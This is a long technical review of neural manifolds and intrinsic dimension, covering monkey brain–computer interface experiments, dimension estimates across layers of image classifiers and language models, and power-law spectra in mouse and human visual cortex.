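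The causal version also predicts how activity responds when an experimenter disturbs it. In the linear rank-one example above, 74% of a push along *m* would remain after 300 milliseconds, compared with 5% of a push perpendicular to both *m* and *n*. A push perpendicular to *m* can still change κ if it overlaps with *n*, so even in an exactly low-rank network, activity outside the subspace can affect activity inside it.

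The analytic version does not require the weights to have any particular structure. Suppose 100 units carry a task signal in two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 4 in each, plus noise with a variance of 1 in all 100 directions. The signal makes up 8 of the 108 units of total variance, or 7%. After projection onto the two signal directions, it makes up 8 of 10, or 80%. The projection makes the plot far cleaner without changing the network. The plot would become just as clean if the other 98 directions contained information the network needed, since the projection would discard that too.

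Fehrman and Meliza (2025), in *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, use two equations to express a distinction close to Humphries's weak and strong principles. On a descriptive reading, an analyst computes a few summary variables *z* from the activity *x*, as *z* = *Gx*. On a generative reading, the activity arises from the variables, as *x* = *Fz* plus noise.

In an artificial network, researchers can compare the plot of the network's activity with its weights. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits a small circuit to a large network's activity. It derives that, if the circuit is right, projecting the large network's weight matrix onto the subspace should give the small circuit's weight matrix. Nobody has a complete weight matrix for a monkey's motor cortex, so neuroscientists have had to test the causal version of the claim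 by intervening.

### Monkeys with an altered cursor

Sadtler and colleagues tested whether monkeys could learn to produce activity outside their usual manifold. They implanted 96 electrodes in the primary motor cortex of two rhesus macaques, J and L. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, using a brain–computer interface that converted their neural activity into cursor velocity. Their hands hardly moved. With a well-calibrated interface, they reached the target on nearly every trial, in about a second.

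Each morning, the team applied factor analysis to the 85 to 91 recorded units, which finds patterns of activity that units share and sets aside the variability private to each one. The team kept ten patterns, or factors, and called the flat ten-dimensional subspace they span the "intrinsic manifold". The interface estimated the strength of each factor, then converted those ten numbers into horizontal and vertical velocity.

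This design allowed two kinds of change. For a within-manifold change, the team shuffled the ten factors before the second step. The monkey's usual activity patterns still moved the cursor, but in the wrong directions, so the monkey could recover by using familiar patterns for different targets. For an outside-manifold change, the team shuffled the units before the first step. The cursor now depended on combinations of units that didn't normally vary together, so the monkey had to produce new activity patterns.

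For example, suppose that the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, and that the cursor moves right when it rises. A within-manifold change would make the cursor move left when the activity rises, so the monkey could still move it right by lowering the activity of both neurons. An outside-manifold change would make the cursor depend on the difference between the two neurons' activity. That difference is always close to zero, so the monkey would have to learn to activate one neuron without the other.

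Monkey J practised each altered mapping for 600 trials and monkey L for 400. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a full return to normal performance). The monkeys regained proficient control across 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance mostly stayed poor across 54 outside-manifold sessions. The P value for the difference was below 10⁻⁶ for monkey J and below 10⁻³ for monkey L.

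The original mapping then returned for 200 trials. After within-manifold sessions, the monkeys were briefly worse at it, which suggests that they had learned something new. They showed little of this after-effect following outside-manifold sessions. The contrast was clear in monkey J but only a trend in monkey L. Neither monkey improved at learning altered mappings over the course of the study.

Sadtler and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. They chose within-manifold and outside-manifold mappings that were equally difficult at first, lay at similar angles to the original mapping and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. Outside-manifold mappings could still have been harder to learn because there were more of them to search through, so for monkey L the team shuffled units in groups, which gave both kinds the same number of possible shuffles (3,628,800).

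The choice of ten dimensions made little difference to the model's fit on most days. Later estimates for single days ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged 9.8, but the ten-dimensional model fitted almost as well as the best one on 78 of 88 days. The team made no claim about the "true" dimension of motor cortex, which they thought would depend on the task. They suspected their simple task had led them to underestimate the dimension, which could explain why the monkeys learned a few of the outside-manifold mappings.

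They concluded that low-dimensional projections can reveal causal constraints on neural activity, and that these constraints presumably come from the underlying circuitry. The first conclusion has good support because the team measured the manifold before each test, and it predicted what the monkeys could learn over the next few hundred trials. There is no obvious reason to expect that from a subspace that only summarized the data. The second conclusion is less secure because the team recorded activity, not connections.

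### Re-aiming and other explanations

*A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* explains the result without assuming any special connections inside motor cortex. It proposes that monkeys learn by "re-aiming". For example, if the activity that normally accompanies a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the monkey learns to aim left to move it up. The circuit in motor cortex stays the same, and only the commands that reach it from elsewhere in the brain change. Learning is fast because the monkey has to adjust only a few command variables rather than the many connections in the circuit.

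The theory's main simulations use a motor cortex with random connections and commands with two adjustable variables, corresponding to a direction in the plane. During simulated calibration, eight dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in firing rates. The activity had more dimensions than the commands because the network is nonlinear. Adjusting the same two variables produced almost no activity outside those eight dimensions. Re-aiming therefore produced consistently smaller errors for within-manifold mappings than for outside-manifold ones, across 100 altered mappings of each kind.

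The random networks reproduced the difference that Sadtler and colleagues found, and so did networks with several other patterns of connections, so low-rank connectivity wasn't necessary for it. In this model, the manifold reflects the few commands that drive motor cortex, and it limits learning because the monkey learns by changing those commands.

Re-aiming also predicts that, after learning, the cursor should make better progress towards some targets than others, in a pattern that depends on the mapping. This is because firing rates can't fall below zero, so commands can increase the population's activity much further than they can reduce it. The original experiment wasn't designed to test this prediction. The correlation between cursor progress and a target's angle from the favoured direction was −0.66 in the model and a weaker −0.41 in 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys.

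Monkeys can learn outside-manifold mappings if they train over several days, and the theory can also accommodate this. With about 15 to 20 adjustable command variables instead of two, the main model reduced its errors on outside-manifold mappings to the level it had reached on within-manifold ones. Searching among that many variables would take longer, which fits the monkeys' slower learning.

In Feulner and Clopath's explanation, the connections within motor cortex do change. They trained a recurrent network on the cursor task, altered the mapping and retrained the recurrent weights. When every unit received a correct error signal, the network learned both kinds of mapping equally well, with about the same amount of weight change. Within-manifold learning did better only when the error signal was noisy or reached only some of the units, or when only some connections could change.

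A brain would also have to work out each neuron's error. Feulner and Clopath had their network estimate these errors by relating its own activity to the cursor's movements. For a within-manifold mapping, six trials gave almost as good an estimate as fifty. For an outside-manifold mapping, the method failed because the network's existing activity contained too little information about the new mapping.

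Sadtler's result could therefore come from a rigid local circuit, a small set of commands, or an error signal that is hard to learn. The bias between targets is some evidence for re-aiming, since the theory predicted it in advance. The experiment isn't direct evidence that motor cortex has low-rank connections, though none of this rules them out. The finding that the manifold limits fast learning holds under all three explanations.

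### Whether low dimension helps a network generalise

Low-dimensional activity might also be useful in itself, though Ostojic and Fusi (2023) describe a trade-off in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*. If activity varies only along the direction relevant to a decision, what the network learns about one stimulus carries over to others that differ in irrelevant ways. But this activity can support few other decisions, because it lacks the information they need.

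Godin and Thivierge (2026) give this idea partial support in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*. They tested a learning rule that continually estimates the main directions of a network's activity and trains the output weights only along those directions. They compared it with FORCE, a standard method that trains on the full activity vector. A network restricted to three dimensions learned to produce a 2 Hz wave with their rule but not with FORCE. An unrestricted network learned it with either. Across their simulations, learning with the new rule was faster, changed the weights less and was less affected by a noisy teaching signal. These advantages in learning a task don't show that the network would handle new cases better.

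Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, directly tested generalization to new cases. They spread each of six three-variable dynamical systems, including the chaotic Lorenz system, across ten noisy input channels by a random rotation. Their model had to predict the next moment of the input using a fixed recurrent network, a trainable "bottleneck" layer and a linear readout. It could predict both new rotations of its training systems and systems it had never encountered. Without the bottleneck, it fitted the training data but failed both tests.

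However, prediction errors fell as the bottleneck layer widened from a few units to ten, the number of input channels, and rose slightly beyond that. The activity within the layer still had about three dimensions, matching the systems that generated the data. This suggests that the network benefited from finding a compact code but learned it best when the layer had more units than the code had dimensions.

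The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from low dimension. The recurrent part of the network was fixed, so removing the bottleneck left only a linear readout to train. The network without a bottleneck therefore couldn't learn a new representation of any kind, low-dimensional or high-dimensional. Rajpal and Goodman also acknowledge earlier evidence that networks can generalise without compressing their inputs, and they don't try to resolve that conflict.

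## The case that language models compress tasks into few dimensions

Unlike low-rank networks, trained language models are not guaranteed by construction to confine their activity to a few directions, so the evidence that they compress tasks has to come from measurement. Researchers run thousands of inputs through a model, record an activation vector for each input at every layer, and estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's set of points. In most models, the estimate rises in the early or middle layers and falls later, and it stays far below the number of units.

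A dimension estimate made from unrelated passages of books and websites describes the variety of general text, while one made from questions on a single test describes a task manifold. Even with a single test, the early layers mostly reflect the question and the late layers the answer, so a low dimension near the output may reveal little about how the model processed the question.

### From image classifiers to transformers

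The rise and fall in dimension across layers first became well known in image classifiers. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It estimated the dimension for 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the results. In two families of networks, VGG and ResNet, this average peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the network. A separate estimate, using about 2,000 images from all categories, put the dimension of the last hidden layer between 12 and 25, although that layer had 512 to 4,096 units. The paper treats estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

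Networks with a lower dimension in that last layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 14 networks. Training produced the pattern, since the dimension barely changed across the layers of an untrained network. When the team trained a small digit classifier on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking. The surfaces were also strongly curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components.

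An early rise in estimated dimension can mean that a network has shrunk one dominant but irrelevant direction, without adding any new ones. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each digit image, uniformly across its pixels, and the estimated dimension of the images fell from about 13 to 3. Brightness now varied so much that it largely determined which images were neighbours, so the set of images resembled a line. A network trained on these images showed an early rise that the original network lacked. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also warns that stretching one coordinate can hide the others from an estimator.

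In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They used ESM-2, which fills in missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts pictures one pixel at a time. They represented each protein or picture as a single point, the average of its token vectors. In three sizes of ESM-2, TwoNN estimates of dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, then dropped to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers. The low value barely depended on the model's size, although the layers ranged from 480 to 2,560 units wide. In Image GPT, the estimates peaked at 25 to 32, depending on the model's size, and then fell to about 22.

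In both kinds of model, neighbouring points had the most in common in the layers where the dimension was low. Some proteins have very different sequences but share an ancestor and a structure. In ESM-2's low-dimensional layers, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were such distant relatives, compared with 40% in the last layer. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that these models expand their input, compress it into an abstract description and then decode it.

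### A phase of abstraction

For language models, the most thorough study, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where the abstract description arises. It tested five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers of 4,096 units. The inputs were 20-token passages from three collections of general text, in batches of 10,000. The study recorded only the last token's vector for each passage, because in these models only the last token can draw on the whole passage.

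GRIDE gave dimensions in the tens. In most of the models, the estimate rose from around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first completes an abstract analysis of the passage's grammar and meaning, which later layers use to predict the next token.

To check this interpretation, they shuffled the tokens of each collection, which preserved the frequency of every word but destroyed grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low in every layer, so the peak isn't just a product of varied vocabulary. They also found no peak in untrained models, and the peak grew as Pythia trained.

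The team next trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract facts from each layer's vectors. Probes for sentence length began to lose accuracy around the start of the peak. Probes for detecting swapped words, an out-of-place word or misordered clauses reached or approached their best accuracy within the peak. The most convincing case is OPT, where the peak came about ten layers later and both changes also came later. The accuracy of classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

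Passages that were nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be close in another model's peak layers. Within a single model, passages that were close in the peak layers were often far apart in the first layer. This suggests that separately trained models come to represent text in similar ways, although some layers outside the peaks also matched across models.

The link to performance is weaker. Models whose peak began earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. A higher peak was only marginally associated with lower error (−0.46, *P* = 0.09). Both figures come from 15 combinations of model and text collection, which are not independent because they involve only five models. Cheng and colleagues call for causal tests, such as removing layers or restricting their dimension.

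Their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues may come partly from differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked for meaning in each point's nearest neighbours, so they could detect it only where it dominated the distances between points. A trained probe can detect meaning in a few directions among many. Meaning could therefore become available to a probe at the peak in dimension but dominate the distances only after compression. That would fit Valeriani and colleagues' preliminary result for the language model Llama 2 70B, in which nearest neighbours agreed most on sentiment at the first low point in dimension.

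Shuffling can also raise the dimension if the points are chosen differently. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured the cloud formed by all 1,024 tokens of a single passage. The cloud's dimension was around 10, compared with about 40 for last tokens drawn from many passages, and it rose when the passage was shuffled. Tokens in a coherent passage have related vectors because they share a subject, and shuffling weakens those relations. Passages that were harder to predict also had higher dimensions.

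All these estimates are small compared with the layers' width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) likewise reports an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the width in six smaller models, or about 8 to 23 dimensions in a layer of 768 units. But these figures come from general text, which uses a model's whole range of abilities, so they don't show how many dimensions one task needs.

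### The manifold of one task

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, came closer to isolating a single task by using multiple-choice questions. They tested 28 models on sets of questions about grammar, news topics, sentiment, cause and effect, and academic subjects. For each set, they took the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the letter of its answer, and estimated their intrinsic dimension with maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37, in layers 768 to 4,096 units wide.

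Joshi and colleagues converted the vectors from each model's intermediate layers directly into predictions, as if each layer were the last, to see when its answer was settled. On the science and mathematics questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the peak in dimension. The peak appeared only when a model ended up well above its baseline accuracy. The researchers suggest that the dimension falls when the answer is settled, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

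The peak in dimension was clearest in the output of each layer's feedforward network. The layer adds this output to a running total, the residual stream, which it passes to the next layer. The stream's dimension changed more gradually. Adding a low-dimensional output doesn't make the total low-dimensional, so the sharp fall in the outputs' dimension overstates how much the model compresses what it passes on. The timing also differed between tasks. When larger Pythia models did arithmetic, accuracy began to rise just after the stream's dimension reached a low point, not a peak.

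More accurate models did not reliably have lower-dimensional representations. Among the Llama models, a lower dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between sets of questions. The correlation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered all the models that beat the baseline. The near-perfect correlation found in image classifiers therefore doesn't hold for these language models.

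Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show how the same token position can represent the question in one layer and the answer in another. They gave several models 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In Llama 3 8B, GRIDE's estimate rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to 14 around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. (Llama 2 7B had no such peak.)

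The team also looked for clusters, meaning regions where the points were densest. When the prompt included five worked examples, the clusters in the early layers of Llama 3 8B closely matched the subjects. In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4, more than 80% of the points came from one subject. After layer 16 there were 10 to 20 clusters, and these corresponded more to the answer letters, especially in fine-tuned models.

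Near the output, the four answer letters need at most three dimensions, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional flat space. If the points form well-separated clusters, one for each answer letter, most of a point's near neighbours belong to its own cluster. The estimate then largely measures what still differs between questions with the same answer, and leaves out the choice of letter. The estimate of 14 for the earlier layers covers questions on 57 subjects, so it isn't comparable with the dimension of a manifold for a single concept, such as the weekday circle.

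### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Few-shot prompting prepares a model for a task by putting worked examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on a set of examples. Doimo and colleagues found that both raised the peak dimension in Llama 3 8B, from 14 to 16.5 with five examples in the prompt and to 21 with fine-tuning. But *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) found that few-shot prompting gave a higher dimension than fine-tuning, in tests that included the same model and benchmark.

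| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | GRIDE, 16th and 32nd neighbours | TwoNN |
| Inputs | 9,181 MMLU questions | 5,000 prompts from each of eight datasets, including MMLU |
| Value compared | Peak dimension | Average over all layers |
| Higher dimension | Fine-tuning | Few-shot prompting |
| Higher accuracy | About equal, by design | Fine-tuning |

Any of these differences, or the details of the fine-tuning, might explain the conflict. The studies support the claim that the two methods produce different profiles, but establishing which method compresses more would require varying these factors one at a time.

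The dimension also depends on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Janapati and Ji tried up to 20 and found that the average dimension rose until about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, it was highest at or near the number of examples that gave the best accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that additional examples lowered the dimension in the last layer. This is compatible with a higher peak in the middle layers, because Doimo and colleagues also saw the dimension decline towards the output when the prompt included examples, whereas it rose again without them.

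### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Dimension also changes as a model learns from general text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining, using 15,000 passages of web text. It measured effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. Like the participation ratio, effective rank is an effective count of directions, but it gives weak ones more weight. For variances of 9 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.4 and the participation ratio is about 1.2.

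Li and colleagues found three phases of training. In the first, the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was increasing. In the second, the rank grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the third, variance became concentrated in the strongest directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during this compression, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test improved throughout the second and third phases. The timing alone doesn't show that compression caused the improvement.

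The team reproduced all three phases in a small mathematical model of training, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than there were tokens in the vocabulary. Language models also meet both conditions.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pythia's intrinsic dimension grew during pretraining. Both results can be true because "compression" refers to different quantities in the two studies. Variance can concentrate in a few strong directions while the points still vary in weaker ones.

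After pretraining, further training on example answers or on human preferences between answers increased the effective rank. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced it and also made the models' output less varied.

### Low rank in the outputs

A model's outputs provide separate evidence that doesn't require estimating the dimension of activations. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The scores are linear functions of the last layer's vector, so a table of them with one row per prompt and one column per possible next token has a rank no greater than the width of that layer.

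*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) extended the table to longer continuations. Each row is still a prompt, but each column now combines a continuation with a possible token after it. The width of the last layer no longer limits the rank of this table, but the paper still found it close to low rank in many models. In OLMo 7B, the strength of the *i*th component (its singular value) fell roughly as *i* to the power of −0.54.

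If component strengths fall as *i*⁻ᵃ with an exponent *a* above 0.5, a fixed number of components gives a chosen accuracy however large the table grows. This is because the error from dropping the weaker components is the sum of their squared strengths, *i*⁻²ᵃ, which stays finite in an endless table only if *a* is above 0.5. An untrained OLMo 1B was below this threshold, at 0.37, so training must have produced the structure.

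But with an exponent so close to 0.5, the "fixed number" can be enormous. If the strengths followed the measured exponent of 0.536 exactly, capturing half of an infinite table's total squared strength would take about 8,600 components, and capturing 90% would take more than ten trillion. In a table with 10,000 components, the first 100 would hold about 62%. The decline has a useful mathematical property, but it is too slow to show that the model has only a handful of dimensions.

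This structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues approximated a target prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts, then generated 15 tokens by combining OLMo 1B's logits for the nonsense prompts alone. The total divergence from the model's own predictions was 4.95, where zero would be a perfect match, compared with 17.56 for a version of the model given only the last five tokens. To find the weights, though, they first had to collect the model's responses to the target prompt followed by various continuations.

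The paper also proves that a simple recurrent model with *d* internal numbers can produce the same outputs if and only if the table has exact rank *d* or less. The model multiplies those numbers by a matrix at each new token. The theorem guarantees that a small state would be enough, but a transformer could produce the same outputs from activity with many more dimensions.

### What the researchers hope to do with it

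Most proposed uses rely on dimension to choose which layers to use, study or change. Valeriani and colleagues recommend choosing the layer at the low point in dimension when no labelled data are available. Searching in that layer improved the detection of distantly related proteins by about 6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the way dimension changes across layers to decide which layers to prune or fine-tune. Joshi and colleagues hope it will locate the layers where a model makes its decision, so researchers can study or intervene in them.

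Viswanathan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the profile, using the dimension of a prompt at each layer of Llama 3 8B. It separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90–94% accuracy on three datasets, while two existing safety classifiers scored 52–80%. On one dataset, accuracy fell to 59–68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens. In another, the harmless examples were ordinary documents, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell documents from instructions.

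A profile can be useful for these purposes even if its absolute values are wrong, as Schulte and Rügamer argue they often are. But it gives only one number per layer, which doesn't identify the coordinates on the manifold or which of them the next layer uses.

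## The case that neural codes are high-dimensional

A low-dimensional code limits what the rest of a network can do with it. Whatever receives a population's activity, such as a neuron or a language model's output layer, usually starts by taking a weighted sum of it. If the activity has too few dimensions, there are distinctions that no weighted sum can make. A network therefore has a reason to use more dimensions than its task has variables. Large recordings from visual cortex suggest that brains do this, although researchers disagree about the extent.

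### A problem that needs a third dimension

Suppose an animal should press a lever when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when it gets both or neither, a rule called exclusive-or. In the simplest code, one unit has activity 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and a second unit does the same for the tone. The four situations are then the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

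A linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not respond when neither the light nor the tone is present. The total is then 0, so *t* must be at least 0. To respond to the light alone and to the tone alone, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the readout also responds when both are present. No choice of weights makes it respond to each one alone but not to both together or neither.

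With a third unit that is active only when the light and the tone occur together, the four situations become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which no longer lie in a plane. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of one half solves the problem.

The third unit has mixed selectivity, meaning that it responds to a combination of variables. The combination has to be nonlinear, because if the unit's activity were just the sum of the other two, the points would still lie in a plane and the readout could not compute exclusive-or. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and their colleagues made mixed selectivity central to the case for high-dimensional codes. They argue that although mixed responses make single neurons in prefrontal cortex hard to interpret, they are useful because they let a simple readout learn many different rules.

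The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables, as the table shows for variables that are either on or off.

| Variables | Situations | Possible yes-or-no rules | Rules a linear readout can follow with one unit per variable | Dimensions that allow every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 15 |

Extra dimensions make it harder to generalise, as Ostojic and Fusi's trade-off implies. In the square, turning on the light changes the activity by (1, 0) whether or not the tone is sounding, so a readout that learns to detect the light in silence will also detect it during the tone. If each of the four situations has its own unit instead, every rule is possible, but learning to detect the light in silence doesn't help the readout detect it during the tone.

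Extra dimensions also leave less protection against noise. If 100 neurons all carry the same variable with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise tenfold, but averaging doesn't help if they carry 100 different variables. Fadanni and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness, which favours few dimensions, and ease of readout, which favours many.

### A power law in mouse visual cortex

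In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues published what is probably the best-known evidence for a high-dimensional code. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice, using a microscope to detect the calcium signals that accompany spikes. Each mouse viewed a set of 2,800 natural images twice, with each image shown for half a second.

Stringer and colleagues showed each image twice to separate responses to the images from the neurons' other activity. Noise in the two responses is unrelated, so multiplying the responses along some direction and averaging over all the images cancels the noise and leaves the variance due to the images. They did this for each principal component, a method they called cross-validated PCA. The variance of the *n*th component was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Natural images also follow a power law, but the neural power law persisted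 when the team removed the one in the images.

The earlier example follows the same law. Its variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gave 24 to 928 dimensions, depending on the measure. Components 11 to 100 together hold about as much variance as components 101 to 1,000, so the spectrum has no natural cutoff for counting dimensions.

### Why the variance might fall at this rate

Stringer and colleagues also proved that a code can't have a much flatter spectrum if it is smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the stimulus produces only a tiny change in the activity. If the stimuli vary in *d* dimensions and the variance of the *n*th component falls as *n*⁻ᵅ, smoothness requires α to be greater than 1 + 2/*d*.

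A model in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) shows where this bound comes from. The stimulus is an angle θ, such as the orientation of a line, so *d* is 1. The population's activity consists of the waves cos *n*θ and sin *n*θ, each with a variance proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ.

1. For a small change in θ, the *n*th wave changes *n* times as much, relative to its size, as the first.
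2. The square of its rate of change is therefore proportional to *n*² × *n*⁻ᵅ, or *n*²⁻ᵅ.
3. Adding these squares over all the waves gives the squared rate of change of the whole population. With ever more waves, the sum stays finite only if α − 2 is greater than 1, so α must be greater than 3.
4. With *d* stimulus dimensions, the number of waves up to a frequency *f* grows as *f* to the power of *d*. The *n*th component then has a frequency of about *n* to the power of 1/*d*, and its squared rate of change is proportional to *n* to the power of 2/*d* − α. The sum stays finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/*d*.

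The lower bound on α is 3 for one-dimensional stimuli, 2 for two-dimensional stimuli and 1.02 for stimuli with 100 dimensions. If α is below the bound, the finest waves dominate the response to any small change, and two almost identical images can produce very different activity. Natural images vary in so many ways that their bound is close to 1. An exponent near 1 would mean that the mouse's code has about as many dimensions as a smooth code can have. The theory also predicts that variance falls faster when the stimuli have fewer dimensions, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in further experiments.

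Tatsukawa and Teramae doubt that the brain needs smoothness for its own sake. They calculated how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate the stimulus and found that precision stays the same when α drops below the bound, because the decoder can still rely on the coarse waves. But a flatter spectrum requires more neural activity. When they included even a small penalty for energy use, the best exponent was exactly at the bound.

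Both explanations assume that the exponent is close to 1, which Pospisil and Pillow (2024) dispute in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. Cross-validated PCA takes its directions from noisy activity, so it can measure the signal along the wrong directions. In their simulations, the method made the spectrum look too flat. They devised an estimator that doesn't need to find the directions first and applied it to Stringer's seven recordings. The exponent was about 0.5 for roughly the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest.

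This spectrum needs 357 components to reach 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/*n* law, so by that measure it has fewer dimensions. But its participation ratio is 1.68 times as high, which indicates more dimensions, because the first ten components are closer to equal in strength. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), emphasises the lower component count and calls the code substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested. An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth code, but it is no longer at the limit, so neither the smoothness theory nor the energy theory explains its value. The 357 components are still far more than the ten or so dimensions Sadtler and colleagues used to describe motor cortex during a cursor task.

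### A similar pattern in people

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for a power law in brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. The scanner measured blood-oxygen signals in cubes of tissue 1.8 millimetres across, called voxels. For each person, the team used some of the images to find directions in which responses to repeated showings varied together, then measured the shared variance on images they had held back. Many of the weaker dimensions were too noisy to detect individually, so the team averaged them in groups.

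Within each person, the variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. The signal was about ten times the upper limit the team obtained by shuffling the image labels. They then rotated one person's responses to match another's and tested the match on new images. People shared many of the dimensions, although this comparison covered a smaller range because only some of the images were shown to everyone.

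Gauthaman and colleagues call the code "scale-free" and its dimensionality unbounded. They argue that any count of its dimensions reflects the size of the dataset. That is true of the number of dimensions with some reliable signal, but a person's visual code could have thousands of these and still have a small effective dimension. The power law they fitted to the human data has an exponent of 1.6. If the variances followed it exactly, the first ten components would hold about 82% of the total variance, and the participation ratio, which measures effective dimension, would be about 4.5 however far the power law continued.

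The exponent depends on the estimator, so Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing their exponent with the one from mice. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* applies the same estimator to both species and reports a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in each, even though a voxel contains about 100,000 neurons and the mouse recordings resolve single cells. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons.

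### Low and high dimension from one estimator

Most evidence for low-dimensional activity comes from simple tasks, while most evidence for high-dimensional activity comes from rich stimuli. The two groups of studies have also tended to measure dimensionality differently. Fadanni and colleagues applied the same estimator, the local version of the full correlation integral, to examples from both groups.

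For the simple tasks, they trained ten recurrent networks on each of 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, including the one that produced the cone-shaped manifold. In some tasks, the network had to respond towards or away from a stimulus, sometimes after a delay. In others, it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli or decide whether two stimuli matched. Nearly all the estimates were between 2 and 4.

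The differences in intrinsic dimension between tasks largely made sense. Responding to a single stimulus gave 2.2 to 2.6, as expected for a cone-shaped surface. Choosing between two stimuli usually gave 2 to 3 when they were shown together. It usually gave 3.5 to 4 when they were shown one after the other, because the network also had to remember the first angle until the second appeared. Parallel analysis gave higher counts, up to 15 in the decision tasks. These counts often varied between networks trained on the same task, while the intrinsic dimension was more consistent.

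For the rich stimuli, Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed recordings from one of Stringer's mice. The original study had used only linear measures, which would also give a high dimension count for something like the ten-wave curve. They kept the directions that contained 99% of the stimulus-related variance and estimated the intrinsic dimension within them.

| | First recording, 2,800 images | Second recording, 2,800 images |
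|---|---|---|
| Local full correlation integral | 215 | 189 |
| TwoNN | about 55 | about 30 |

The participation ratio was about 140, and it took about 1,200 components to reach 95% of the variance. Fadanni and colleagues put the dimension at about 150. They found no sign of curvature at any scale they tested, so a low-dimensional curved surface is an unlikely explanation. They attribute the lower TwoNN estimates to that method's known bias in high dimensions.

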